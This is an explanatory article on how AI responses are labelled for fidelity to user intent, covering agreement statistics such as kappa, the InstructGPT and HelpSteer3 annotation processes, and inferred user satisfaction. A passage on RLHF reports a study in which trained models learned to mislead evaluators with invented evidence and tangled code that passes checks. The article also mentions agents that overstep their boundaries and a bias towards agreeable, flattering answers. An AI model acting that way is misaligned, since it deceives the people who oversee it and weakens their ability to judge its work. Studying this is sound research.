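# How responses are labelled for fidelity to user intent, and how far annotators disagree

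## What an intent-fidelity label records and how agreement is measured

A written request to an AI assistant is an incomplete record of what the user wants, so a response can follow every word of it and still be useless to them. Intent fidelity, a term the researcher Peng also uses, is the degree to which a response or action serves what the user wanted, beyond the literal words of the request. To train a system for intent fidelity or to measure it, developers need examples that someone has already judged. A label is a recorded judgment of one example. It is a first-party label if it comes from the user who made the request, and a third-party label if it comes from another person or a model, who has to infer what the user wanted. The labels a developer treats as correct are called the ground truth, even though they may be wrong.

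### A shorter email to a landlord

A tenant whose heating has been off for nine days drafts a long email to her landlord, recounting two earlier phone calls and asking for a repair by Friday. She asks an assistant to make it shorter. The response is a third of the length, polite and free of mistakes, but it leaves out the Friday deadline.

Her literal instruction was to cut the length. Her immediate wish was a shorter version of this particular email, ready to send. Her final goal in writing to the landlord was to have working heating by Friday. She also had standards she would never have thought to mention: the email should stay accurate and civil, and still sound like her. The response follows the instruction and meets most of the standards, but it fails the goal. Two sensible annotators could disagree about whether it meets her immediate wish.

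Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, makes a similar division between "immediate desires", "final goals" and "background desiderata". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from (an immediate desire). Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed probably wants the whole program to work (a final goal), and would be annoyed to get it back in a different programming language (a background desideratum). The literal instruction is not a separate layer. Reading it too literally is one way to get the immediate desire wrong, since Anthropic wants Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally".

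Interpreting a request too liberally also matters for labelling. Suppose the response had kept the deadline and added a threat to withhold rent, to get the heating fixed faster. The threat might serve the tenant's final goal, but the tenant did not want it. Anthropic warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells the model to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The same list also includes the user's wellbeing, which goes beyond intent, because a response can give people exactly what they wanted and still be bad for them. A label that mixes the two no longer measures intent fidelity alone. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses the document to rank responses, so these distinctions can directly affect training.

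A third-party labeller reading the landlord email works out what the tenant wanted, then decides whether the response delivered it. Some datasets cover only the first step. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) assembles 49 existing collections of text and speech whose labels record what a speaker or writer meant, with no response to judge. On a subset of 470 cases chosen to be hard, it estimates human performance at about 81%. Inferring intent is therefore unreliable on difficult material, and an intent-fidelity label also requires a judgment about the response.

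Researchers can test a model's grasp of intent without labelling individual responses. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* compares a model's answers to requests that share a goal but differ in wording, and to requests with different goals. It then splits the variation in the answers into a part due to intent, a part due to wording and a remainder. If a model follows intent, its answers should change when the goal changes and hold steady when only the wording changes. This method checks consistency, so it can miss an error that the model repeats under every wording. For example, if a tenant asks for an email that mentions a Friday deadline, an assistant that always leaves the deadline out could still do well on the test. Someone has to read the email and judge it to catch the omission.

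### The forms a label takes

That judgment can go on record in several forms.

| Form of label | What a labeller might record for the landlord email | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Did not serve the intent | Testing a monitor; pass rates on a benchmark |
| Graded score | 2 out of 5 | Average scores on a benchmark |
| Pairwise preference | The version that keeps the deadline is better | Training a reward model |
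| Per-criterion score | Shorter: yes. Civil: yes. Deadline kept: no | Finding out why responses fail |

A reward model learns from labels how to score new responses, so that training can push an assistant towards high-scoring ones. If annotators preferred a brisk email that left out the deadline, the assistant learns to leave deadlines out. A monitor is a classifier that scores responses or actions and flags those that seem to depart from the user's intent. Testing a monitor ultimately requires yes-or-no labels, because it either flags a case or lets it through.

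Each label format loses some information. A pairwise preference produces a winner even when both emails omit the tenant's deadline, so it cannot show that either email did what the tenant wanted. An overall score of 2 out of 5 might mean a missing deadline or a rude tone. Per-criterion scores separate these problems, but only if the criteria cover the deadline.

A benchmark can use more than one form of label. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants set aside a remembered preference when appropriate. Each of its 1,227 items presents the same user preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. When a model picks from four ready-made replies, it gets 1 for choosing the reply that follows the preference and 0 otherwise. When it writes its own answer, a model judge (a language model that does the labelling) scores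 the answer's reliance on the preference as 0, 0.5 or 1, and separately scores whether the answer suits the situation.

One of their cases shows why the separate score is useful. A user who drinks only hand-poured coffee is at a market counter and has credit only for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and walking to another shop. The judge gave that answer full marks for using the preference and 0 for fitting the situation, whereas a single label for "followed the user's preference" would have recorded a success.

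Measured agreement also depends on the form of the label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. On those unanimous items, which should be the easiest, a model judge scored 0.63 against the human label on a graded scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no label. Much of that gap arises because coarser labels generally raise agreement. For example, two labellers who give the landlord email a 1 and a 2 on a five-point scale disagree, but both would mark it as a failure on a yes-or-no label.

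### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to read, but labellers who pay no attention also agree some of the time: two people tossing coins will match on about half of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

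$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each annotator uses each label. When the only labels are "good" and "bad", $P_e$ is the product of the two annotators' rates of "good" plus the product of their rates of "bad". Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals $P_e$, and negative when it is lower than $P_e$.

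Suppose two annotators label 100 shortened emails and agree on 82. The table gives kappa for two ways that could happen.

| | Both say good | Only one says good | Both say bad | $P_o$ | $P_e$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each calls 50 good | 41 | 18 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Each calls 90 good | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |

In the lower row, each annotator labels ten emails bad, but only one email is labelled bad by both. Two people who each picked ten of the hundred emails at random would also overlap on one, on average. The 82% agreement comes almost entirely from both annotators labelling most emails good.

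When both annotators call the same share $p$ of responses good and disagree on a share $d$, the formula reduces to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

The denominator is the disagreement expected by chance, which shrinks as the labels become lopsided. With $d$ at 0.18, kappa is 0.64 when each annotator labels half the responses good, 0.44 when each labels 80% good, and 0 at 90%. For a rare failure that each annotator marks in one response in 100, the two must agree on about 99.2% of responses to reach a kappa of 0.60.

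Work on labels often uses other measures related to kappa. Fleiss' kappa extends the same comparison of observed with chance agreement to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, and it handles any number of annotators, graded scales and missing labels. Weighted kappa counts near misses on a graded scale as partial agreement. James treats alpha as equal to Cohen's kappa when two annotators each give every item a yes-or-no label. The two are nearly equal in that case; for the lower row above, alpha is 0.005.

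### When nearly every label is the same

Labels are often lopsided in practice, which can make the results look absurd. After revising some of the situations, Lu and colleagues had two annotators check 200 of their item pairs and reported raw agreement and kappa for five questions.

| Question for the annotators | Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply in this situation? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
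| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Do the two situations make a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is this candidate reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

On the controlled comparison, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. Chance agreement and observed agreement are both 99.5%, so kappa is 0. On whether the preference was still valid, both annotators said yes all 400 times, which makes kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The question with the lowest raw agreement has the second-highest kappa because its labels were more evenly mixed. The question about whether the preference applies has a kappa close to its raw agreement because each pair contains, by design, one situation where the preference applies and one where it doesn't.

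Kappa can be low even when annotators agree on most items, if nearly all the labels are the same. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox, and it is common in recent papers. Three experts who checked the labels in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". The paradox also affects graded scores. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two sets of scores for the form of the summary matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 wherever one annotator used only the dominant label.

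The usual response is to blame the statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two substitutes alongside raw agreement. One is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for yes-or-no labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. The other is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that lopsided labels do not inflate. For the 200 labels from the annotators who each called 90 emails good, kappa is 0, PABAK is 0.64 and AC1 is 0.78.

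However, annotators can have a high AC1 and still disagree about which responses are bad. Those two annotators called 19 emails bad between them but agreed on only one. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets low kappa as evidence of this kind of disagreement. Its three model judges marked nearly every answer "false" on one category, so they agreed most of the time, but the low kappa showed that they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. Lu and colleagues found the same thing on a small scale. One of their annotators rejected three requests as unnatural or unanswerable and the other rejected six, but they rejected none of the same requests.

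Either reading can be right, depending on the number of rejections. One rejected pair out of 200 is too few to show whether two people can recognise a bad pair, so a kappa of 0 there means almost nothing. But if two annotators reject 19 emails between them and agree on only one, that is decent evidence that they have different ideas of a bad email.

Agreement on rare violations matters for monitors, because their purpose is to find exceptions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, compared model judges with human labels. For one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, kappa ranged from 0.85 on file-reading violations to −0.02 in another category. The paper attributes the negative scores largely to the rarity of some violations, after a review of the judges' written reasoning. Rarity can explain the low scores, but agreement still provides no evidence that the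 judge can spot those violations. Getting that evidence would require a sample that contains more of them. Until then, the raw counts (how many cases each labeller flagged, and how many both flagged) are more useful than any coefficient.

### Why figures from different studies do not rank

Kappa and raw agreement can rank two labellers differently on the same data. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of labelled web pages, compared a large general model with a much smaller one trained for the labelling. On one category, the educational level of a page, one model had higher raw agreement and the other had higher kappa.

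Agreement is even harder to compare across studies, because the mix of good and bad responses changes, as do the labellers, the form of the label and often the statistic. The experts with 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.067 have a higher percentage than the PairPref annotators judging candidate replies (87.72% and 0.728) but a far lower kappa. Neither comparison shows which group labelled more carefully. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts require 0.80, but the same two annotators could meet either cut-off on an even mix of emails and miss both on a lopsided one. James likewise warns that scores are not always comparable across metrics. Some studies report several statistics side by side, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does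 with alpha, kappa and exact agreement, which at least lets a reader see whether a low coefficient comes with lopsided labels. Comparing percentages and kappas from different papers means very little without the label counts behind them.

### Agreement is not validity

Suppose the labelling instructions tell annotators to check only that the tenant's rewritten email is shorter, polite and grammatical. Every annotator would pass it. Over a batch of such emails, some of them rude or rambling, kappa could be close to 1 even though every pass given to an email that had lost its deadline was wrong. Agreement measures reliability, which is whether another annotator would give the same label. Validity is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to, in this case whether the tenant got what she wanted.

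Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that it is a mistake to treat agreement as evidence of validity, because annotators can misread a concept or a vague instruction in the same way. Their interviewees mostly knew this but still aimed for high agreement because reviewers and other outsiders expect it. Intent is especially difficult to label, and Harvey and colleagues use determining a speaker's intent as an example of an extremely subjective annotation task.

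Low agreement does not prove that labels are bad, either. If one annotator notices the missing deadline and the other skims past it, they disagree, but the first is right. Giving each annotator the same item again some weeks later can help explain a disagreement. An annotator who changes her label was probably guessing or tired. If both annotators repeat their original labels, they hold different views of the task. Researchers rarely run this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found 56 reporting one.

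The PairPref check shows that high agreement between annotators does not guarantee correct labels, even in careful work. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985. Yet the answer they agreed on matched the benchmark's original label for both situations in only 180 of the 200 pairs, and in 16 pairs they both reversed it. All the mismatches were in pairs whose situations Lu and colleagues had rewritten before the check, so the rewriting probably caused them. The kappa alone would not have shown that one pair in ten needed rechecking.

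Detecting such errors requires a reference to compare the labels with, which annotation projects lack. Harvey and colleagues point out that a team with the ground truth for every item would have no need to annotate. Teams instead use substitutes, such as expert labels on a subset or the annotators' majority vote. For the landlord email, the tenant is a better authority because she knows what she wanted, but the annotators developers hire usually cannot ask her.

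## Labels from hired annotators

OpenAI used third-party labels from hired annotators to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the process step by step, and later preference datasets have kept most of it.

### From a prompt to a training example

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's Playground web page. OpenAI dropped near-duplicates, took at most about 200 prompts from each user and filtered out personal information. It also had labellers write prompts to get the project started. The reward model's training set contained 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from labellers, so about a fifth of the requests did not come from real users. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for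 a piece of writing, and such requests rarely have a single right answer.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with OpenAI's researchers. They also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The ranking test selected people who ranked responses as the researchers did, but the process could not test whether candidates understood what users wanted, because no user was there to confirm it.

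The new labellers were trained, received written instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This close contact was a response to earlier problems with outsourced labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that such labels were informative but not as good as the authors' own. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes hands-on management of labellers as an attempt to close that gap.

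Labellers saw each prompt and several model responses, but were told nothing about who had sent the prompt or how that person would use the answer. OpenAI told them to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluations defined helpfulness partly as "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". In borderline cases, labellers were to choose the response they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it substitutes the labeller's preferences for the user's.

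The labels also covered more than intent. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a response that served the user's intent better than another could still rank below it.

Labellers scored each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the correct instruction. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties, so four responses gave up to 6 pairs and nine gave up to 36. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, the reward model $r$ learns by minimising

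$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. A lead of one point corresponds to about 73%. The prediction matches the user's own choice only as far as the labeller guessed correctly.

Thirty-six pairs from one ranking also provide far less evidence than 36 separate judgments. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together prevented this.

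### How often the annotators agreed

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened and whose labels it did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. These rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55 if ties are left out. Screening evidently did not make labellers more consistent, unless the second group judged easier responses.

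The rates are close to those in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where people chose the better of two summaries. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the hired labellers were not obviously less reliable. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and it reached about 95% when they had discussed the cases. Discussion can reveal a detail that one person missed, but it can also lead one person to adopt the other's opinion, so the 95% does not prove that they chose the right summary.

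When two labellers disagree about a pair, one of them has picked the response the user would have liked less (assuming the user has a preference). Labellers disagreed on 27% of pairs, so at least 14% of the labels must be wrong. The share could be much higher, since labellers can also agree on the wrong response. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so nobody could see which ones another labeller would have judged differently.

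Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic problem, which is that their labellers had not written the prompts and so might misunderstand what the user had intended. One of the paper's example prompts reads, in full, "start with where". Labellers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, but that figure counts only the cases where a labeller noticed the difficulty. The tenant's request to shorten her email would look perfectly clear, yet an annotator could not tell from her draft whether she would rather lose the Friday deadline or the account of her two phone calls.

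Another approach is to have annotators play the user. For Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). This leaves annotators with less guessing to do, but the label records what a paid stand-in wanted. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also places the dataset in a first generation of preference data that relied on weak models and simple prompts, with limited quality control.

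### Two newer datasets

HelpSteer3-Preference, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used the same process on a much larger scale. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses that 17 models gave to prompts people had sent to chatbots. NVIDIA's contractors required annotators to have a relevant degree for the science tasks and software engineering experience for the coding tasks. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and briefly explained their choice.

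The guidelines tie helpfulness scores fairly directly to user intent. A response earns the top score if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for" and the lowest if it completely missed what the user wanted. Annotators are then supposed to base the strength of their preference on the gap between the two responses' helpfulness scores.

The dataset's weighted kappa is 0.89, much higher than the 2022 figures, but some of the increase comes from filtering. Wang and colleagues remove a sample if any annotator says neither response is valid. They then keep the three annotations that agree most with each other, and drop the sample if those differ by more than two points. Suppose five annotators give −2, −1, −1, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first response. They would keep the first three scores, discard the two that clearly favour the second response,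 and record the first response as slightly better.

Keeping only the annotations that agree most can greatly inflate measured agreement. If five people toss coins to choose between two responses, at least three will always match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce a kappa of 1 from noise. The effect is weaker on a six-step scale, and when only three people judged a pair there is no one to discard. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control, for their high agreement. Removing outliers may well make the data better for training, but the 0.89 describes only the annotations that were kept, and some of the discarded samples were probably requests whose intent was hard to read.

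UPHELD, the dataset presented in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, keeps its annotators' disagreements. All five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa between annotators is 0.33. Full agreement among five people is hard to reach, though. If any two annotators agreed on 73% of two-way choices and made their errors independently, all five would agree on only about 42% of items. UPHELD also used finer scales for two of its three questions, which lowers agreement further.

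Professional writers composed conversations, and language models then produced alternative versions of individual turns. Annotators compared the two versions without being told which was which, and rated how similar they were in content and in style. These ratings measure resemblance to what a writer would have said, which is not quite the same as fidelity to the user's intent. The third question, whether the model's version was a reasonable way to continue, comes closer. The instructions suggest that annotators imagine being the user and ask whether they would be happy with the reply.

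In one example, a user couldn't decide which car to buy. The writer's reply suggested test-driving a popular truck, while the model's reply asked six questions on topics such as budget, passengers and fuel. An annotator marked the questions as an unreasonable continuation. The guidelines allow that verdict for excessive length, but an undecided buyer might have found the questions more useful than the suggestion. Such verdicts were unusual. Every model except a baseline that gave random replies scored well above 80% for reasonableness, so this label, though the closest to intent, was the least useful for telling the models apart.

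### Errors that annotators share

Random errors lower agreement because two people rarely make the same mistake on the same item. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies to reduce random errors. Agreement does not expose errors that all the annotators share. Kraus and Kroll give the example of UCLA researchers who worked hard to get their coders to agree on how violent television programmes were. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime.

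Annotators' instructions can also cause shared errors in preference data. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility about what can be known, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could predict the result accurately, then listed some possibilities. The user presumably wanted to hear that the pumpkin would be smashed.

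Labellers agree partly because they share tastes. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices they had trained on. Preferences evidently carry over from one labeller to another, but this test cannot distinguish good judgment from a common bias.

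One suspected bias is a preference for responses that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested for it in three datasets. They used a model to score how far each response agreed with a claim the user had made, then compared the scores of the preferred and rejected responses.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
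|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Chatbot Arena's votes come from users of a public website, not hired annotators. Community Alignment was designed to capture differences in values, and its annotators come from five countries.

When the two responses in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. This preference is modest, and much of it may be justified, because a response should agree with a user who is right. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. For the same kind of invalid claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and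 colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. That seems right, though a reward model could still learn from many justified cases that agreement in general scores well. We also can't tell from the comparison why annotators chose as they did, since an agreeable response may be better in other ways.

Training a model on human approval can expose weaknesses in human judgement that do not show up in the original labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes each. The evaluators were experienced and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged responses from a model before and after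 reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced them.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions; Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs; two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

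Training hardly made the models more accurate, but evaluators approved their responses more often. In the first row, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained model's answers, so they had not become lazy. The trained models had learned to present invented or selective evidence more convincingly, and to write tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. Most evaluators got worse, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

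Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem rather than reinforcement learning in general. The programming result is less direct evidence about human approval, because its reward came from automatic tests chosen to imitate how people check code. The models were also small by current standards, at about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have done better. Wen and colleagues could detect the problem only because they had the right answers. A developer without those answers would see approval rise but not know whether users were better served.

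### What more annotators per item would fix

If all the disagreement among InstructGPT's labellers were independent random error, each labeller would be right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of five would be right about 97% of the time. Paying for more annotators therefore works well against errors caused by carelessness and fatigue. Collecting several labels per item also shows which items people dispute.

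The same majority vote can make a shared error worse. In Wen and colleagues' first row, evaluators accept 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. If five evaluators judged each wrong answer independently, each with that chance of accepting it, a majority vote would accept about 33% of wrong answers before training and about 77% after. Adding evaluators helps only while the typical evaluator is right more often than wrong, and some answers will fool nearly everyone. For those answers, more time or a way to check the evidence would help more.

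A more varied group of annotators can help with biases that come from a shared background. Of the 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 44% were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative groups may be less inclined to reward unwarranted agreement. Community Alignment's small gap fits that idea, but its annotators also worked on different examples under different instructions.

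Neither numbers nor variety supplies information that the prompt leaves out, such as which parts of her email mattered most to the tenant.

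## Labels from the users themselves

The tenant knows which parts of her email mattered, so she can compare the shortened version with what she intended. A few days later, she will also learn whether the landlord has sent anyone to fix the heating. A hired annotator knows neither what she intended nor what the landlord did. Developers collect some of this information by asking users to judge the response, and some by inferring their judgment from what they write next.

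### Ratings, thumbs and votes

A service can ask for a rating when a conversation ends, often on a five-point scale. Chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each response, so users can give a yes-or-no label with one click. Chatbot Arena shows users two answers to their own prompt and asks them to pick one. When a coding agent asks permission before acting, a user's refusal is also a label.

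These are all first-party labels, but they carry little detail. A thumbs-down on the landlord email might be a complaint about the missing deadline, the tone or the wait, and the buttons give the tenant no way to record that she wanted the deadline kept. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a critique of the feedback features in chatbot interfaces, objects more broadly to the focus on fitting outputs to users' preferences and calls for companies to talk with the public about what language models are for.

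Users' votes also share some of hired annotators' biases, such as the lean towards agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena.

### Reading the user's next message

A user who ignores the buttons may still show in her next message whether the response satisfied her. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) used this idea to train a chatbot. A bot's message gives little sign of whether it will satisfy the user, but a reply such as "What are you talking about?" clearly shows that it didn't.

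*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) measured how much the user's next message helps a classifier detect satisfaction with a bot's response. Given only the conversation and the response, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied cases) of about 75%. Adding the user's next message raised this to about 95%. The gain was much smaller on conversations from a public deployment, where a related score rose from about 65 to 71. Some of the difference is because the classifier had not trained on those conversations. Users in the deployment were also free to say nothing about a bad response, so their next message might not show that they were dissatisfied.

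Later work turned the idea into rules. *WildFeedback* (2024) counts thanks, praise and following the assistant's suggestions as signs of satisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats words such as "don't" and "not" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction and combines them with a model's score for the response. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which covers developers' prompts to coding assistants, adds a "cannot judge" label for messages that contain no clue. The table applies these rules to the landlord email.

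| The tenant's next message | Likely label | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, that's great!" | Satisfied | She hasn't noticed that the deadline is gone |
| "You left out the deadline." | Dissatisfied | Very little |
| "Don't mention the phone calls." | Dissatisfied, because of the "don't" | She has thought of a new requirement |
| "Now write one to my insurer." | Cannot judge | She got what she needed, or she gave up |

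Some of the rules depend on the assistant's habits as well as the user's. *Reading Between the Lines* treats an apology in the assistant's next response as a sign that the user had complained. An assistant that apologises too readily would make its users look unhappier than they are.

A label inferred this way is a third party's reading of what the user wrote, so labellers can disagree about it. For *WildFeedback*, four experts labelled 50 conversations, and the model's labels matched theirs with a kappa of 0.685. That is decent agreement about whether a message contains thanks or a complaint, but it doesn't measure whether the users who said thanks had got what they wanted.

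Agreement seems to be far worse when the label is a general verdict on the exchange. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to mark interactions as good, bad or unknown from the user's follow-up message. According to a summary of the paper on Solveo's company blog, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression and only 1.7 for multimedia requests.

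The researchers checked their classifiers against human labels on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post about the paper, reports that the check used 149 conversations and that the human annotators' kappa was 0.13 for interaction quality and 0.46 for conversation topic. Lopsided labels may partly explain the 0.13, since good interactions probably outnumbered bad ones in the check as well. Even so, annotators who agree this little on interaction quality cannot confirm that a classifier judges it correctly.

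*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different paper covering India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, shows how much easier other labels can be. Its classifier sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and matched one author's labels with a kappa of 0.82 on roughly 50 conversations per country. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement among people and the other measures agreement between a person and a model. But a transcript usually shows what a conversation is for, and often not whether the user was happy with it. David Deming, a co-author of the 2025 paper, wrote in his newsletter Forklightning that classifying messages is "an art rather than a science", partly because the full context behind a query is rarely visible.

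If the classifier's error rates stayed the same throughout, the rising ratio of good to bad interactions would suggest that users became happier. The value of the ratio is much less reliable, and so is any claim that a given user got what she wanted.

### Annotators guessing at users' satisfaction

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, collected labels from both users and annotators for the same conversations, so we can check how well annotators guess the users' labels. They recruited 51 users and 25 "agents", all students or staff at a university. The agents were people who imitated an AI search system by looking up answers online and replying in a chat window. Users brought their own questions, so each had a real need for the answer.

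The study ran for 45 days and produced 1,131 usable dialogues. Soon after each one, the user graded every turn and then the whole dialogue from 0 to 4, where 3 meant satisfied and 4 highly satisfied.

Nine annotators, in groups of three, then graded dialogues on the same scale. They were asked to put themselves in the user's place as far as possible. When a group disagreed, each member first reconsidered alone, knowing only that the group had disagreed. Next, each saw the other two members' original grades and could revise again. Finally, the three met to explain their grades and tried to reach a consensus. As an alternative to the meeting, one of the researchers acted as a senior annotator, who read all three members' reasons and chose a final grade.

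The table shows the results for whole dialogues. Chu and colleagues compared the user's grade with the median of the three annotators' grades.

| Stage | Fleiss' kappa among annotators | Same grade as the user | Same grade if 3 and 4 count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 33.3% | 61.6% |
| Reconsidered alone | 0.18 | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Saw the others' grades | 0.40 | 35.8% | 64.2% |
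| After discussion | 0.96 | 34.6% | 62.9% |
| Senior annotator's grade | n/a | 37.7% | 66.0% |

Discussion brought the annotators to almost perfect agreement with one another, as intended, but hardly brought them closer to the users. Their labels matched the users' own in 53 of 159 dialogues before discussion and 55 after. A project that reported only the final kappa of 0.96 would look excellent, even though its labels matched the users' in only about a third of dialogues.

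The figures in the table probably describe the harder dialogues. When all three annotators initially gave the same grade, the user gave that grade too in 62% of cases. When only two annotators agreed, the user matched the pair in 48% of cases. Those two patterns covered more than 85% of dialogues, so the match rate across the whole set can't have been much below 41%. The table's 33% must come from a harder subset, most likely the dialogues that were revised because the annotators had disagreed. That would also explain the negative kappa, since excluding every unanimous dialogue removes most of the agreement.

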